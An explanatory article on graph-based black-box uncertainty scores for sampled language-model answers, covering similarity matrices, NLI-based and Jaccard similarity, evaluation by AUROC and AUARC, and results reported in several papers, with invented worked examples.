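# Graph-Based Uncertainty Scores for Sampled Language Model Answers

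## From several sampled answers to one number

A graph-based uncertainty score estimates how much a language model's possible answers to a question disagree with each other. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. To compute the score, a user asks the question several times, compares the answers in pairs, treats the similarities as a network, and reduces the network to one number, which is higher when the answers disagree more.

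The scores are for people who can see only a model's text. A wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, so a single answer does little to help them decide whether to pass it on. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list four things a system can do with an uncertainty score: abstain, check the answer against an outside source, route the question to a stronger model, or defer to a human expert. The simplest arrangement is selective answering, in which the user sets a threshold, passes on the answers to questions that score below it, and withholds or checks the rest.

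White-box methods for estimating uncertainty use token probabilities or the model's internal states, while black-box methods use only the generated text. All four graph scores are black-box, so they can be used with the many commercial models whose interfaces, as Wang and Zhang point out, expose neither token probabilities nor internal states. Another black-box method, which takes less computation, is to ask the model once how sure it is, but the confidence it states may reflect a learned way of speaking more than its chance of being right.

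### The recipe

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Generating with Confidence*, proposed three of the four scores and gave a common procedure for all of them. The work first appeared in May 2023 as a preprint, *Generating with Confidence* (2023), and then in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. For a question x the procedure runs:

1. Sample m answers to x from the same model.
2. Compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers.
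3. Reduce the table of similarities to a score U(x), an uncertainty for the question as a whole (a confidence, by contrast, attaches to one particular answer).

Sampling requires choosing how many answers to draw and at what temperature. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution from which the model draws each token. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, which leaves nothing to compare. Raising it makes the answers more varied but also less accurate. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measured this trade-off on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers without any supporting text, and found that its uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones best at a temperature of 0.5. The paper tested entropy scores rather than graph scores, on the OPT family of models, so 0.5 is only a reasonable starting point. Wang and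 Zhang sampled at 1.0.

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and reported that fewer than 20 are often enough, while Wang and Zhang used five. Each extra answer requires another call to the model. The number of pairs to compare grows faster, since m answers form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five answers and 45 for ten. However, comparing the pairs usually takes less compute than generating the answers, because a much smaller model can do it.

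Step 2 has to compare the answers by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its token probabilities between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", even though it is not uncertain about the answer. The usual tool for detecting such equivalence is an NLI model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another. Step 3 uses only the resulting table, so a pair that the classifier misjudges distorts every score computed from the table.

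NumSet, the oldest of the four scores, counts the semantic sets among the answers, which are groups of answers that share a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues formed these groups to compute semantic entropy (the entropy of the distribution over meanings), and then tested the count by itself. They sampled ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given paragraph, the difference was much smaller (1.27 and 1.77). These figures are the basic evidence that samples disagree more when the model is wrong. They are averages, though, and the model still tended to give answers with the same meaning when it was wrong, especially on CoQA.

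Lin and colleagues adopted the count and added three scores that use the graded similarities instead of a yes or no for each pair. EigV is a continuous version of the count, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarity table. Deg is the average dissimilarity between answers. Ecc, short for eccentricity, measures how far the answers lie from their common centre when they are represented as points in space.

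### Answers as a graph, and two examples

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of nodes with edges between them. Here each sampled answer is a node, and the similarity of two answers is the weight of the edge that joins them. The table of all the weights is the similarity matrix W, with one row and one column per answer. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) gives the standard conditions: no weight is negative, a weight of 0 means that no edge joins the two nodes, and the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i, so W is symmetric. The degree of a node is the sum of its row,

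d_i = w_i1 + w_i2 + … + w_im,

and the degree matrix D holds the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each answer has similarity 1 with itself, which puts a 1 in every diagonal place of W and means that a degree always includes the answer's own 1. An implementation that leaves the diagonal at zero gets different degrees, and different scores.

Two small examples make the scores easier to compare. Their answers and similarities are invented to keep the arithmetic short. Both examples use the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and m = 5.

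In case A, the model gives Canberra in three wordings ("Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra"), "Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once, a split of 3/1/1. In case B, it gives Canberra in two wordings, Sydney in two wordings and Melbourne once, a split of 2/2/1.

Soft similarity, which may take any value from 0 to 1, is 1 for an answer with itself, 0.8 for two answers in the same group and 0.1 for two answers from different groups. Case A then has this matrix:

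| | Canberra 1 | Canberra 2 | Canberra 3 | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Canberra 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Canberra 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sydney | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

And case B has this one:

| | Canberra 1 | Canberra 2 | Sydney 1 | Sydney 2 | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
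| Canberra 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Canberra 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sydney 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sydney 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

In case A, each Canberra answer has degree 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.8, and the Sydney answer has degree 1.4. In case B, each Canberra answer and each Sydney answer has degree 2.1.

Hard similarity allows only the values 0 and 1. Every 0.8 becomes 1 and every 0.1 becomes 0, so an answer's degree is the size of its group (3 for Canberra in case A). The hard graph has three pieces with no edges between them. The soft graph is connected, because every answer has at least a weak edge to every other.

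Both cases contain three meanings, but most people would call B more uncertain because A has a clear majority and B has a tie.

### How to tell whether a score is any good

A score is useful for selective answering if wrong answers tend to come with higher uncertainty than right ones. Testing this takes a set of questions with known answers, a score for each question, and a mark of right or wrong for the answer that the model gave. Suppose there are four questions, again invented:

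| Question | U(x) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.1 | right |
| Q2 | 0.3 | wrong |
| Q3 | 0.5 | right |
| Q4 | 0.8 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Here Q2 and Q4 are wrong and Q1 and Q3 are right, so there are four pairs. Q4 scores above both Q1 and Q3, while Q2 scores above Q1 but below Q3. Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Ties are common with NumSet because, with five answers, it can only take whole-number values from 1 to 5.

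The direction of AUROC is easy to get backwards. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the chance that a *correct* answer has the higher uncertainty, and add that higher values are better. Read literally, that would give the four questions 0.25. Their results for the count of distinct meanings, 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, only make sense if AUROC is the chance that an *incorrect* answer has the higher uncertainty.

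AUROC summarises the whole ranking and leaves open what a user gains by withholding answers. The accuracy-rejection curve shows that directly. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed it for medical classifiers that work from microarray data, a field where earlier comparisons had classified every sample however low the confidence. The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of questions rejected, with the most uncertain going first. For the four questions it has these points:

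| Rejected | Kept | Accuracy of what is kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | Q1, Q2, Q3, Q4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Q4 | Q1, Q2, Q3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Q4, Q3 | Q1, Q2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Q4, Q3, Q2 | Q1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

AUARC is the area under this curve. If each point stands for a step a quarter wide, the area is the average of the four accuracies, about 0.67. (Straight lines between the points would give a slightly different figure.) Interpreting an AUARC requires two reference values. A random ranking gets, on average, the accuracy with nothing rejected, here 0.50. A perfect ranking, with the two right answers ranked as most certain, gets (0.50 + 0.67 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.79, the maximum for these four answers. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a random ranking averages 0.95. AUARC is therefore a fair way to compare scores on the same set of answers, but not across models or datasets.

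The two measures can also disagree. Take two right and two wrong answers, and order them from least to most uncertain. The orders right–wrong–wrong–right and wrong–right–right–wrong both have an AUROC of 0.5, but their AUARCs are 0.58 and 0.42. The second order has a lower AUARC because its most certain answer is wrong and is kept at every rejection level. AUARC is more relevant for someone who plans to publish only the few least uncertain answers.

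Lin and colleagues tested their scores on question-answering datasets with several language models popular at the time. They concluded that a simple measure of how much the answers differ in meaning can reliably predict the quality of a model's responses.

Wang and Zhang tested the three scores of Lin and colleagues on four more recent models (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini). They sampled five answers per question on TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, Deg reached an AUROC of 0.782, EigV 0.776 and Ecc 0.772. AUROC varied far more across these combinations than between scores, with Deg alone ranging from 0.717 (GPT-5-mini on CoQA) to 0.837 (the larger Qwen3 on TriviaQA).

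On the same benchmark, four ways of asking the model once for its confidence averaged between 0.70 and 0.77, no better than the graph scores. Asking five times and averaging the stated confidence raised these results to between 0.79 and 0.83. The comparison is not exact, because the averaging also changes which answer the model gives. Still, anyone already drawing five samples could ask for a stated confidence in each and test this method alongside the graph scores.

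All of these figures depend on how the answers are marked. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3, while Wang and Zhang had another language model, GPT-5.1, judge the answers. Rejecting correct answers because they are worded unusually makes a good uncertainty score look worse than it is.

AUROC and AUARC also use only the order of the scores. Doubling every U(x) in the four-question table would change neither result, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a U(x) of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error. Kuhn and colleagues chose a ranking measure partly because testing probabilities on free text would have required adding up the model's probability for every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which nobody can do. Wang and Zhang wanted figures they could compare with observed accuracy. They set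 aside 50 questions per dataset for tuning, which included converting raw scores into confidences between 0 and 1, and they treat the calibration results for methods of this kind as secondary to the AUROC.

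## Scoring the question or scoring one answer

Each question in the four-question table had a single answer, so one score could describe both. When a model gives five different answers to the same question, the user has to choose whether the score should describe the question or one of the answers.

### Two definitions

*Generating with Confidence* distinguishes uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the question x and is high when the distribution of answers the model could give is widely spread. Confidence, C(x, s), also depends on a particular answer s and is high when s lies where the model's answers concentrate.

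Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a number y, where the prediction follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is an uncertainty, since it has one value for the whole distribution. For a particular value y, the negative z-score

C = −|y − μ|/σ

can serve as a confidence. If μ is 10 and σ is 2, the variance is 4 whatever value the user has in mind. The value 10 gets a confidence of 0, the highest possible, while 11 gets −0.5 and 16 gets −3.

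For text, the corresponding white-box quantities are

U(x) = −Σ p(s|x) log p(s|x) and C(x, s) = p(s|x).

The uncertainty of a question is the entropy over all possible answers, and the confidence in one answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Someone who sees only the text can't compute either, so the graph scores estimate them from similarities between the sampled answers. NumSet and EigV score only the question, while Deg and Ecc each have one version for the question and another for individual answers.

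The literature doesn't use "uncertainty" and "confidence" consistently. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores and noted that some papers treat the terms as interchangeable, while others reserve "confidence" for a single answer. They write U(x, y) for a score that depends on the answer y. It is safer to check whether a score's formula takes an answer as an input than to rely on its name.

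### What each score can decide

Deg gives case A an uncertainty of 0.55 whether the user is about to publish "Canberra" or "Sydney". A threshold of 0.6 lets both answers through, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks both.

The answer-level version of Deg divides an answer's degree by m. Each Canberra answer gets 2.8/5 = 0.56, while Sydney and Melbourne get 1.4/5 = 0.28. A user who publishes only answers with confidence above 0.4 would publish Canberra and withhold the two wrong cities.

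This works only because case A has a majority. In case B, the Canberra and Sydney answers all get 2.1/5 = 0.42 and Melbourne gets 0.28, so we can use the confidence to rule out Melbourne but not to choose between the other two. If the model had said "Sydney" three times and "Canberra" once, Sydney would score 0.56.

Use of U suits decisions about the question, such as whether to refuse it or route it to a stronger model. Either choice discards all of the current model's answers, so it doesn't matter which was best. The same is true of fetching documents before trying again, one of the uses that Agnimo and colleagues list. C is suited to decisions about a particular answer, such as which of the m samples to show or whether to release an answer that has already been generated. A system can also use both, first using U to decide whether to answer and then C to choose the answer. Lin and colleagues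 evaluated the two separately and suggested that methods combining them might better predict the quality of answers.

They also tested using Deg to choose an answer, drawing 20 per question and keeping the one with the highest confidence. On TriviaQA with Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-13B, the average sampled answer was right 61.2% of the time and the chosen one 75.8%. This comparison overstates the benefit, though, because the model answered at temperature 1. At 0.5, the average answer was right 74.4% of the time, and choosing by Deg raised this only to 77.5%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, choosing among 20 answers at temperature 1 gave 38.6%, below the 40.7% for an average answer at 0.5. Someone who only wants more accurate answers should therefore lower the temperature before generating and ranking 20 samples.

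### Total uncertainty only

U(x) measures total uncertainty, which includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, and a better model or more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, so even a perfect model would face it. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl (as of 2023). Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

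The graph scores can't separate the two components. Suppose one model knows all about that game and answers "2017" half the time and "2018" the other half, while another half-remembers the date and guesses between the same two years. If their answers have the same wording, they produce the same similarity matrix, so every score computed from it is the same for both models. A user would need other information to tell them apart, such as each model's answers to a clarified version of the question.

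Lin and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that separating the components is often complex and that practical applications typically don't require it. They add that if the questions are about equally open-ended, a ranking by total uncertainty should still reflect the ranking by epistemic uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a set of trivia questions, but it fails for a mix of "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Can you recommend a novel?", because good answers to the second question differ even when the model knows plenty of novels.

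### Testing the two versions

Lin and colleagues tested the scores in two settings. In the first, they used U to predict a question's expected accuracy, meaning the share of its m sampled answers that are right (0.6 in case A). In the second, they used C to predict whether each answer is right. They computed the AUROC or AUARC on the first sampled answer to every question, then on the second, and so on, and averaged the m results. EigV has no answer-level version, so every answer gets its question's U.

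The figures below use m = 20 and entailment similarity, the probability an NLI model gives that one answer entails the other. They date from 2023 and are for language models of that time. Another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, marked the answers as right or wrong. When the researchers checked 99 of its marks per dataset by hand, they agreed with 98% on TriviaQA and 91% on CoQA.

This table gives the AUARC, in percent, on TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B:

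| Ranking | U against expected accuracy | C against each answer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.18 | 61.18 |
| EigV | 85.01 | 85.01 |
| Ecc | 84.66 | 88.17 |
| Deg | 85.27 | 88.86 |
| Perfect | 87.03 | 91.24 |

EigV has to stay at 85.01 because it ranks the questions in the same order for each of the 20 draws. Averaging the accuracy of the answers it keeps over the draws therefore gives their expected accuracy.

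Deg rises by 3.6 points, but this overstates the improvement because the best attainable score also rises, by 4.2 points. It rises because a perfect ranking of answers can reject an occasional wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right, while a perfect ranking of questions keeps it. The prediction–rejection ratio, one of the measures in the study by Agnimo and colleagues, gives a fairer comparison. It is the share of the distance from random to perfect ranking that a score covers. Calculated from the table, the ratio for Deg is 93% when ranking questions and 92% when ranking answers, while the ratio for EigV falls from 92% to 79%.

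In the second setting, both scores rank the same answers, so comparing them there avoids the moving maximum. Deg has an AUROC of 94.60 and EigV has 86.47. Some of this difference could come from the formula rather than from scoring answers individually. When Lin and colleagues gave every answer the Deg uncertainty of its question, the AUROC was 87.09, so scoring each answer separately accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.1 points.

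The advantage grows with the number of samples. The answer-level version of Deg was only 1.4 points better than the question-level version with three answers per question, 4.0 points better with five, and 6.3 points better with ten. Someone who draws five answers, as Wang and Zhang did, should expect roughly half of the gain measured with 20.

### When the gain disappears

The same comparison is possible for all four models in the study. This table gives the change in AUROC, in points, when Deg scores each answer instead of the question (m = 20, entailment similarity):

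| Model | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | +7.51 | +6.74 | +8.05 |
| OPT | +5.63 | +7.57 | +5.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | +0.33 | −1.00 | +0.32 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | −0.23 | −2.17 | +0.38 |

The gain is large for the two older models, LLaMA and OPT, and close to zero for the two newer ones. On CoQA with gpt-3.5-turbo, the answer-level Deg has an AUROC of 69.36, lower than both its question-level version (71.53) and EigV (72.17). Lin and colleagues conclude that confidence is the more reliable indicator of whether a given answer is correct, but their results hardly support this for the two newer models.

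A likely reason is that the newer models' samples were too similar to each other. This is an interpretation of the tables in *Generating with Confidence*, which doesn't make the claim itself. If a model's 20 answers to a question are all right or all wrong, there are no right answers for C to separate from wrong ones. C still varies a little between the answers because of differences in wording and errors by the NLI model, and U averages out this noise.

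Two results fit this explanation. First, the best attainable AUARC for gpt-3.5-turbo on CoQA rises only from 97.45 to 97.80 between the two settings, which means that the model's answers to a question were nearly always all correct or all incorrect. Second, the lead of Deg over EigV for LLaMA on TriviaQA shrank from 8.1 points at temperature 1 to 0.7 points at temperature 0.5 (89.24 against 88.50). Lowering the temperature makes the samples more alike without changing the model or the questions.

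Temperature may also explain the LLaMA 2 results, since Lin and colleagues sampled that model at 0.6 and the other three at 1. It can't explain the gpt-3.5-turbo results, so that model's answers must have been uniform for some other reason. Before choosing between U and C, it is worth marking all m answers to a few hundred questions and counting how many questions have both right and wrong answers. If few do, a question-level score will work almost as well as an answer-level one.

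### Star graphs: scoring an answer against references

In 2025, Li, Chen and colleagues presented three more answer-level scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for Black-box LLMs via Star Graphs Connectivity* at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. All three are confidences by the definitions above, despite the word "uncertainty" in the title.

The method starts from one target answer, the one that the user wants to judge, and M further answers to the same question, called references. The target forms the centre of a star: an edge joins it to each reference, and no edge joins two references. The weight s_i of an edge is the entailment similarity between the target and reference i. With nine references this takes nine comparisons instead of 45. The three scores measure how strongly the star holds together:

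- Graph density is the average of the similarities, (s_1 + … + s_M)/M.
- The adjacency radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the star's similarity matrix, which here has zeros on the diagonal.
- The Laplacian radius is the largest eigenvalue of D − W, a Laplacian without the normalisation. It has no simple formula, but it always lies between 0 and M + 1.

The adjacency radius does have a simple formula, the square root of the sum of the squared similarities. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a value p for the centre and a value q_i for each reference. The matrix row for reference i gives s_i p = λq_i, and the row for the centre gives s_1q_1 + … + s_Mq_M = λp. Substituting the first equation into the second gives λ² = s_1² + … + s_M².

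In case A, with the other four answers as references, the scores are:

| Target | Similarities | Density | Adjacency radius | Laplacian radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 2.54 |
| Sydney | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

All three separate the two answers, as Deg did. Graph density is a rescaled version of Deg. Adding the target's similarity of 1 with itself to graph density and dividing by M + 1 gives the Deg confidence (for Canberra, 2.8/5 = 0.56), so the two always rank the same answers in the same order.

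The adjacency radius can score answers differently from density because it squares the similarities, which favours a few close matches over many loose ones. A Canberra answer in case B has similarities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which give a radius of 0.82. A target with similarities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 has the same density but a radius of 0.56.

Li and colleagues tested the scores on short answers from five models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using four question sets. The target was the greedy answer, which the model produces by always taking the most probable next token, and there were nine references. GPT-4 judged whether the target was right. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent:

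| Score | Llama-3.2-3B, SciQ | Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | Qwen1.5-32B, SciQ | Qwen1.5-32B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigV | 58.39 | 69.65 | 72.26 | 79.50 |
| Deg | 65.85 | 72.65 | 77.22 | 83.26 |
| Semantic density | 69.94 | 74.08 | 79.17 | 87.65 |
| Graph density | 76.61 | 77.04 | 82.58 | 90.17 |
| Adjacency radius | 78.14 | 77.72 | 82.44 | 90.06 |
| Laplacian radius | 77.09 | 77.21 | 82.63 | 90.19 |

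SciQ consists of science questions. Semantic density is an earlier answer-level score that also needs token probabilities. Li and colleagues report that each of their three scores beat all ten existing methods in the comparison, on every model and dataset. The three scores differ by at most about 1.5 points in this table, so there is little reason to prefer an eigenvalue to a plain average.

Graph density beats Deg by 4 to 11 points, which is odd because the two scores should rank answers identically. Li and colleagues don't specify in the main text which version of Deg they used. If they had used the confidence version, computed from the same ten answers, the two results would be equal. They probably used the question-level version, in which case the lead mostly measures the gain from scoring individual answers, this time on newer models than LLaMA-13B.

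Li and colleagues may have enlarged that lead by drawing the references with diverse beam search. It builds several answers side by side and pushes each to differ from the ones before it, so the samples vary more than they would with ordinary sampling. The scores themselves use only text, but diverse beam search needs the model's token probabilities during generation. A user of a commercial model would usually have to draw the references by raising the temperature instead, which the main experiments don't test.

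## Comparing the answers in pairs

Cases A and B use invented similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. With real answers, a program has to compute the similarities from the text, and how it does this can matter more than the choice between EigV, Deg and Ecc. *Generating with Confidence* compares three similarities. One counts shared words, and the other two use an NLI model's probabilities of entailment and contradiction.

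### Word overlap

Jaccard similarity treats each answer as a set of words. It divides the number of words that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Canberra" and "It's Canberra" have one word in common and two in total, so their similarity is 1/2. Here are some other pairs, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Pair | Shared words | Words in total | Jaccard |
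|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |

The only pair of answers in the table that can't both be right has the highest similarity. The first three pairs are the Canberra answers of case A. With these values, and 0 for every pair that involves Sydney or Melbourne, the Deg uncertainty of case A is 0.74 instead of 0.55. If the model had given each of the five answers as a single word, the uncertainty would be 0.56, and if it had given each as a full sentence, only 0.16. The answers split 3/1/1 each time, so the differences come entirely from the wording.

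Jaccard similarity takes little compute and needs no classifier, but as Lin and colleagues note, it ignores word order and misses negation. For example, "It is Sydney" and "It is not Sydney" share three of their four words. Jaccard similarity also misses synonyms. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model answered the question "How was he traveling then?" with "by foot", "on foot", "walking" and "with his own feet", among other wordings. These all mean the same thing, but "by foot" and "walking" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.

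### Building the table with an NLI model

An NLI model can recognise that "by foot" and "walking" are equivalent. Building W with one takes five steps:

1. Put the question in front of each answer.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair of answers, in both orders.
3. Turn its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function.
4. Average the results for the two orders.
5. Set the diagonal to 1.

Lin and colleagues gave the classifier the question and one answer, a separator, and then the question again with the other answer. The question is necessary because "Canberra" alone makes no claim, so it can't entail or contradict anything. Their classifier was an off-the-shelf version of DeBERTa-large. A model this small is enough because comparing two texts doesn't require knowing which one is true.

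For each ordered pair, the classifier outputs three raw scores, called logits, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the three results, so that they add up to 1. Suppose one answer is "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" and another is "Canberra". With invented logits, the two orders might give:

| Order | Logits | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
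|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Shorter answer first | 0, 1, −2 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The longer answer entails the shorter one, but the shorter one leaves out the territory, so entailment is much less likely in the other order. The two similarities that Lin and colleagues take from these outputs are

a_entail = p(entailment) and a_contra = 1 − p(contradiction).

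The edge weight is the average over the two orders, w_ij = (a_ij + a_ji)/2. For this pair it is 0.56 with entailment and 0.97 with contradiction. Averaging makes W symmetric, as the normalised Laplacian requires, but it loses the difference between the two orders. An entailment probability of 0.56 in both orders would produce the same edge, even though neither answer would then be a more specific version of the other.

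The diagonal needs its own step because softmax never returns exactly 1, even for two identical texts.

Twenty different answers form 190 pairs, and the classifier makes two comparisons per pair, or 380 in total. Lin and colleagues report that this took about 0.8 seconds on a machine with eight A6000 graphics cards, while generating the 20 answers took between 2 and 11 seconds. Identical answers need no comparison, so most questions need fewer than 380. Five answers need at most 20.

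### Entailment or the absence of contradiction

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the contradiction-based similarity is also the sum of the entailment and neutral probabilities. It is never lower than the entailment similarity, and the two differ most for neutral pairs, where neither answer implies or excludes the other. These pairs have a high similarity in a contradiction-based graph and a low one in an entailment-based graph.

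Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the question of why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The reference answer is close quarters and poor hygiene. The model's ten answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds", "because it happened just as farming season began" and the unfinished "because they were". Most are poor, but few exclude each other, since a plague can be devastating for several reasons. EigV was low when computed from contradiction and high when computed from entailment. The high score was more useful here because most of the answers were poor.

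Entailment could also mislead on this kind of question. If a model gave five different and correct reasons for the plague's severity, they would also be neutral towards each other, and an entailment-based uncertainty score would still be high. Contradiction suits questions with several compatible answers, provided the model's answers are usually sensible.

The choice of similarity measure matters less for a question with only one right answer. When Lin and colleagues asked for the lead singer of the Stylistics, the model produced ten different names, and all three measures gave high uncertainty.

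### Which similarity worked best

Lin and colleagues concluded that the choice of similarity generally mattered more than the choice between EigV, Deg and Ecc, and that entailment worked best. These are some of their AUARCs, in percent, for the question-level version of Deg with 20 answers:

| Questions and model | Entailment | Jaccard | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 41.07 | 40.17 | 37.27 |
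| Natural Questions, OPT | 18.43 | 18.56 | 15.08 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA 2 | 63.41 | 61.97 | 63.07 |
| Natural Questions, gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.35 | 72.95 | 75.21 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 85.27 | 84.29 | 85.04 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 81.50 | 80.39 | 80.86 |

The results for the two older models on Natural Questions give the clearest support for their conclusion. With LLaMA, changing the similarity measure shifts Deg by 3.8 points, while the three entailment-based scores differ by at most 0.7 points. On TriviaQA, the corresponding differences are much closer, at 1.0 and 0.6 points.

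Jaccard does surprisingly well for LLaMA and OPT on Natural Questions. A plausible reason is that these models saw five example questions with short answers before each new question. When answers are just names or dates, two with the same meaning often use the same words. This advantage would be weaker if the answers were full sentences that repeated the question, like the Canberra and Sydney sentences above.

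The preference for entailment doesn't extend to the newer models. In the answer-level results for LLaMA 2 and gpt-3.5-turbo, Deg has a higher AUROC with contradiction than with entailment in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but by at most 1.5 points. Jaccard ranks last in all six. One run of the classifier gives both probabilities, so a user can build both graphs and compare them on a few hundred marked questions with almost no extra computation.

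### Hard and soft similarity

The averages in W are soft similarities. A threshold, such as 0.5, turns them into the hard ones that NumSet needs to form its groups.

A threshold exaggerates small differences in similarity and hides large ones. A cutoff of 0.5 puts similarities of 0.49 and 0.51 in different categories, but 0.51 and 0.99 in the same one. Some pairs of answers are also neither the same nor completely different, so neither category is correct. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to "What city was Zeus the patron god of?"

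Yes-or-no verdicts can also conflict. Suppose a third answer is "Olympia, Greece", with a similarity of 0.7 to "Olympia" and 0.6 to "Greece", while "Olympia" and "Greece" have a similarity of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the long answer matches both short ones, but they don't match each other. Sameness of meaning should be transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), so any division into groups must contradict at least one of the three verdicts.

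In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) measured the consistency of one such classifier, a version of DeBERTa-large. Its entailment verdicts were transitive 97.0% of the time. Its contradiction verdicts were the same in both orders 92.8% of the time, although contradiction should not depend on order. These rates are high, but ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so occasional conflicts are likely when a model samples many answers.

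With soft similarities, the graph in the Olympia example keeps the values 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, so no choice is needed. But soft similarities depend on the classifier's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match the real frequency of entailment. If a classifier gives 0.98 to nearly every pair it labels as entailment, including the pairs it gets wrong, the graph is almost the same as one with hard similarities.

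Lin and colleagues adjusted the probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. This temperature is separate from the one used to sample the answers. For the logits 3, 1 and −1, the entailment probability is 0.87 at a temperature of 1, almost exactly 1 at 0.1, and 0.43 at 7. A low temperature thus moves the graph towards hard similarity, and a high one flattens the differences. Changing the temperature also changes the values of Deg and EigV, so the threshold for withholding answers must then be chosen again.

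### Text features instead of probabilities

An NLI model's probabilities describe how well three labels fit a pair of texts. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), in *CSS*, argue that these labels contain too little information about meaning to group answers well. They built the graph using only the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned images to place matching pictures and texts close together.

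CLIP turns each answer into a list of 512 numbers. For each pair of answers, Ao and colleagues multiply the two lists entry by entry, compress the product to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions in which data varies most), and derive one edge weight from the result. The weight measures how alike the features of the two answers are. The edge has no direction and doesn't record whether the answers contradict each other, so related but incompatible answers might still have a large weight.

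Using the same three scores, they report that AUARC improved by an average of 1.5 to 2 points over the NLI graph. AUROC also rose in most cases, but for Deg with gpt-3.5-turbo it fell from 82.93 to 81.77 on TriviaQA and from 81.31 to 80.01 on Natural Questions.

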